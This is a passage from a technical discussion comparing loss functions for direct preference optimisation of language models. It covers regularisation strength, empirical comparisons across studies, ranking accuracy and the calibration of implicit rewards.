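With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peak win rates were similar and occurred at similar KL divergences, but the $\beta$ at the peak was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and mostly about 10 for the others.

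These values only partly fit Tang and colleagues' expansion around a margin of zero, which implies that the exponential loss needs the same $\beta$ as the squared loss, and that the logistic and Savage losses need twice as much. In the experiment, the exponential and logistic losses both performed best at roughly ten times the squared loss's $\beta$. Perhaps the margins grew large enough for the losses' tails to affect the results. The performance peaks may also be too flat to locate precisely, since the paper elsewhere describes $\beta \approx 1$ as the best value for the logistic loss over all of training.

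In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels, and a PaLM 2 model compared 2,000 summaries with those of the reference policy. All six losses did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. In head-to-head comparisons at $\beta = 0.1$, they mostly performed about equally well.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a loss on the dataset's pairs limits the KL divergence. With a large $\beta$, the squared penalty on log-ratio differences and the KL divergence rose together during training, but with a small $\beta$, the policy moved further from the reference and the two tracked each other much less closely. This fits their mixture-of-Gaussians example.

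The similar peak win rates don't show that all six losses recover the same probabilities. In the fourth section's three-response example, DPO and IPO had win rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other at the same KL divergence, although only DPO recovered the Bradley-Terry reward. A win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so this experiment couldn't have detected a difference that small. Testing whether a loss recovers the probabilities requires comparing the policy's margins with known preference probabilities. The relabelled dataset would suit this test if the preference model outputs a probability for each pair, as such models usually do, but the paper reports only win rates and divergences.

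### Later comparisons

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight methods with equal effort, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. In their main experiments, they trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and scored them on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, two sets of test prompts with a language model as judge. They report that after tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse.

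This is better evidence than a comparison at a single $\beta$, but we can learn little from it about the shape of the margin loss. Of the eight methods, only IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with another function of the same margin. SimPO and ORPO keep the logistic function and change the score. The other four are largely or entirely "pointwise" methods, which separately push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down. Unlike a margin loss, a pointwise loss changes when both scores rise by the same amount. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses mattered most. They did not test the hinge, exponential or Savage loss.

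Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 variants of DPO, including IPO and a hinge version. Li used each variant to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times on pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. DPO averaged 49.8% on the test problems. After a correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

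The experiment could have missed gains of several points, since even ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant after correction. Li later discovered that a bug had made the training pipeline ignore its random seeds, so some of the repeated runs may not have been independent. After fixing the bug, Li retrained some of the methods three times each. IPO then scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. That 3.1-point gap is larger than the 1 point or so that Li attributes to the choice of loss. With 7 billion parameters, DPO scored higher than IPO, at 83.9% to 81.4%.

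Regularization could explain either result, because Li used $\beta = 0.1$ throughout. Li's IPO loss is smallest when the log-ratio difference is $1/(2\beta) = 5$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.2$ in the notation used here. By Tang and colleagues' expansion, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ behaves like IPO with $\beta = 0.05$ near the reference. IPO therefore regularized about four times as strongly as DPO.

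### Why different losses can train similar models

The theory describes minimisers, but training usually stops before it reaches one. Tang and colleagues observed that, for a given $\beta$, a developer can probably reach a chosen KL divergence and win rate by training for the right number of steps. If training reached an exact minimiser, further steps would change neither quantity. In practice, stopping early has some of the regularising effect that $\beta$ has in the theory.

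The first steps are nearly the same for all six losses. Training starts at the reference policy, where every margin is zero, so the gradient of the average loss is

$$\varphi'(0)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla u\big].$$

In the first gradient step, the loss affects only the factor $\varphi'(0)$, which is negative for all six losses, so the step has the same direction for each. Optimisers such as Adam also remove most of the difference in size, because they rescale each update by the typical size of recent gradients. The choice of loss starts to change training noticeably only when the margins are far enough from zero for the slope of the loss to differ between pairs. A short run with a small learning rate may end before this happens, and a long run introduces overfitting, which depends on the dataset and the number of epochs as well as the loss.

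Data coverage can also hide differences between losses. With only one pair per prompt, no three responses are all compared with one another, so there is no loop of comparisons around which logistic and squared margins could add up differently. Li's results also depended heavily on the test problems. The best and worst of five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, which supplied the training problems, but by only 0.5 points on MATH, which is harder. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) advises changing the data before changing the loss, because "data usually dominates small algorithmic differences".

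An experiment that swaps only the loss function still changes several things at once. Plotting win rate against KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues do, removes much of the difference in regularization, but the effects of the loss's shape remain mixed with those of the optimiser and the stopping point. Separating them would require training with each loss until it stops improving on held-out data, and doing so on several datasets with different coverage.

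### Steeper losses and larger margins

Mohri and Zhong report much larger differences. They trained Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with a required margin of 1 and measured final ranking accuracies of 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for a cubic hinge loss, averaged over five runs. They say these results confirm their margin-capacity profile, according to which losses that grow faster on the wrong side are better suited to models of limited capacity.

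The paper doesn't specify whether these accuracies are for training pairs or held-out pairs. Its appendix gives the number of steps (550), the learning rate and the size of the trainable adapter, but no data split. The accuracies are very unlikely to be for held-out pairs. Each HH-RLHF pair was labelled by a single rater, so 99.7% accuracy on new pairs would require raters to agree almost always. Liu and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter ranking model matched about 70% of held-out labels on a task built from the same Anthropic data.

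If the figures are for training pairs, they measure how quickly each loss fits the labels. Suppose the required margin enters as a shift, so that each loss has the form $\varphi(u-1)$. The cubic hinge is then about six times as steep at a margin of $-3$ as at zero, compared with 2.5 times for the squared loss and 1.3 times for the logistic loss. The cubic hinge therefore concentrates training on the labels that the model contradicts most strongly. This speeds up fitting, but with one label per pair, some of those labels will be mistakes or minority opinions. A model that matches 99.7% of the labels has probably memorised many that it should have ignored. Consistency results concern ranking error on new pairs, and the experiment doesn't test whether the cubic hinge lowers it.

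In another experiment, Mohri and Zhong used 100 pairs of responses that meant the same thing in different words. DPO finished with a loss of 0.17 and a margin of about 1.7. SA-DPO, their method with distance-dependent margins, finished with a loss of 0.003 and a margin of about 6.3. Under the sigmoid, these margins correspond to preferences of 85% and 99.8%. Mohri and Zhong interpret the difference in loss as SA-DPO relaxing the margin on synonyms, but the ideal margin for two responses that mean the same thing is presumably near zero, and SA-DPO ended further from it than DPO did.

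It is also unclear why DPO stalled. The reported loss and margin for SA-DPO imply an average shift of about 0.5, which raises the slope of the logistic loss at zero only from 0.50 to 0.62. Some other setting may have differed between the runs. For example, the paper gives $\beta = 1$ for SA-DPO in its main experiments but no value for the DPO baseline.

The evaluations on real data do use test pairs. Mohri and Zhong split them at the median semantic distance between the two responses in each pair and call the closer half ambiguous. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

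| Model and test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback, most ambiguous 20% | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

SA-DPO leads in every row, mostly by 2 to 3 points over DPO. The 11-point gain on the most ambiguous pairs is harder to interpret, because accuracy on the ambiguous half of the test set rose by only 1.8 points. If the most ambiguous pairs are a fifth of the whole test set, they make up two-fifths of that half, and the gain on them alone should raise its accuracy by 4.4 points. SA-DPO must then have done about 4 points worse than DPO on the rest of the half. If they are instead a fifth of the ambiguous half, SA-DPO would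 have done about half a point worse on the rest.

The tuning was also uneven, because Mohri and Zhong chose SimPO's margin by grid search on validation data and scaled SA-DPO's margins to the same average, but report no search for DPO. They also generated responses to 200 prompts with the Qwen models, and PairRM, a small model trained to compare responses, scored SA-DPO's higher than DPO's 58.5% of the time. With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%.

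### Do trained models rank responses correctly?

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* counts a pair as correct only if the policy itself is at least as likely to produce the preferred response as the rejected one, which is a stricter test than checking the sign of the margin. By this standard, widely used models from 2023 and early 2024 got fewer than half the pairs right on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instruction-following comparisons.

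| Model | Raw probabilities | Length-normalized | Median ideal, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

Length explains part of the low scores. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so longer responses tend to be less probable, and annotators often prefer the longer one. Suppose the preferred response has 100 more tokens than the rejected one and the reference policy gives each extra token a probability of one half. The reference odds are then about $2^{100}$ to 1 against the preferred response. With $\beta = 0.1$, reversing them would take a margin above 6.9, which corresponds to about 99.9% of annotators preferring the longer response. If only 90% do, the exact DPO minimiser still ranks the pair wrongly by raw probability. Its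 margin has the right sign and recovers the 90%, so the low score wouldn't mean that the loss had failed.

The last column is meant to allow for this. It gives the accuracy of the policy that minimises the DPO loss exactly, whose odds are the reference odds multiplied by $\big(\eta/(1-\eta)\big)^{1/\beta}$. The figures are medians over a range of $\beta$. The paper estimates $\eta$ by the share of raters who chose the preferred response. When all raters agree, the estimate is 1 and the formula gives infinite odds, so the paper substitutes a value just below 1. But a few raters often agree by chance, so these accuracies are probably too high and the gap between 42% and 99% is probably overstated, though it is hard to tell by how much.

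The same paper also reports training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run it describes in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the decrease in loss came from larger margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. This is consistent with the formula, since training must overcome the reference policy's log-odds before the raw ranking changes.

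Higher raw ranking accuracy didn't always mean better text. Early in training, the Pythia model's ranking accuracy and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together. Later, ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving while the win rate fell. This supports Wills and colleagues' distinction between agreeing with annotators on given pairs and generating good responses.

*FocalPO* (2025) points out that DPO emphasises pairs the model ranks wrongly, and proposes focusing on correctly ranked pairs instead. In Li's sweep, this method did not significantly improve on DPO.

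Benchmarks for reward models test the implicit reward, so they measure the sign of the margin relative to the reference. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a separate reward model of similar size, scored 70.0%. When the task was to pick the best of several responses, they scored 31.1% and 49.2%. Developers usually train separate reward models with the logistic loss too, so the training data and the way DPO ties the reward to a policy are more likely causes of the gap than the loss.

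### Are implicit rewards calibrated?

Researchers can check whether the probabilities from a loss's link are right without knowing $\eta$ for any single pair. They group held-out pairs by predicted probability and count how often the first response wins in each group. If the predictions are calibrated, it wins about 70% of the pairs with a prediction near 70%. The average gap between the predicted and observed win rates is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) uses to evaluate explicit reward models.

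No one seems to have published a measurement of this kind for the implicit rewards of language models trained with different losses. The theoretical distinction between losses that recover only the order of preferences and losses that also recover their probabilities is therefore still untested in language models trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC.

Such a test would have to leave out the hinge loss, which has no link, and use the right link for each of the other losses. Applying the sigmoid to IPO's margins, for example, would turn a 95% preference into 71% and make IPO look badly underconfident.

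A low calibration error also doesn't show that a model has learned anything about preferences. *RewardUQ* includes each pair in both orders, so the first response wins exactly half of all comparisons. Before its first update, a DPO model has a margin of zero on every pair, so it always predicts 50% and its calibration error is zero. Held-out log loss would reveal this problem because it also penalizes predictions that don't distinguish between pairs.

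Some experiments measure the calibration of the policy's confidence in its answers, rather than the calibration of the preference probabilities implied by its reward. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on question-answering tasks using DPO with $\beta = 0.05$, and found that the model's confidence was less reliable than after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. This can happen even if DPO recovers the preference probabilities perfectly. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the first is preferable 80% of the time. The correct reward margin is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, but the policy's odds are $4^{1/\beta} = 4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one. The implicit reward then predicts a preference of exactly 80%, while the policy gives the first answer almost every time.

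One earlier result suggests that the implicit rewards themselves can become overconfident. In Agarwal and colleagues' summarization run, DPO's average margin at the end of training was about 7.3, which corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 99.9%. Human annotators agree far less often than that when comparing summaries.
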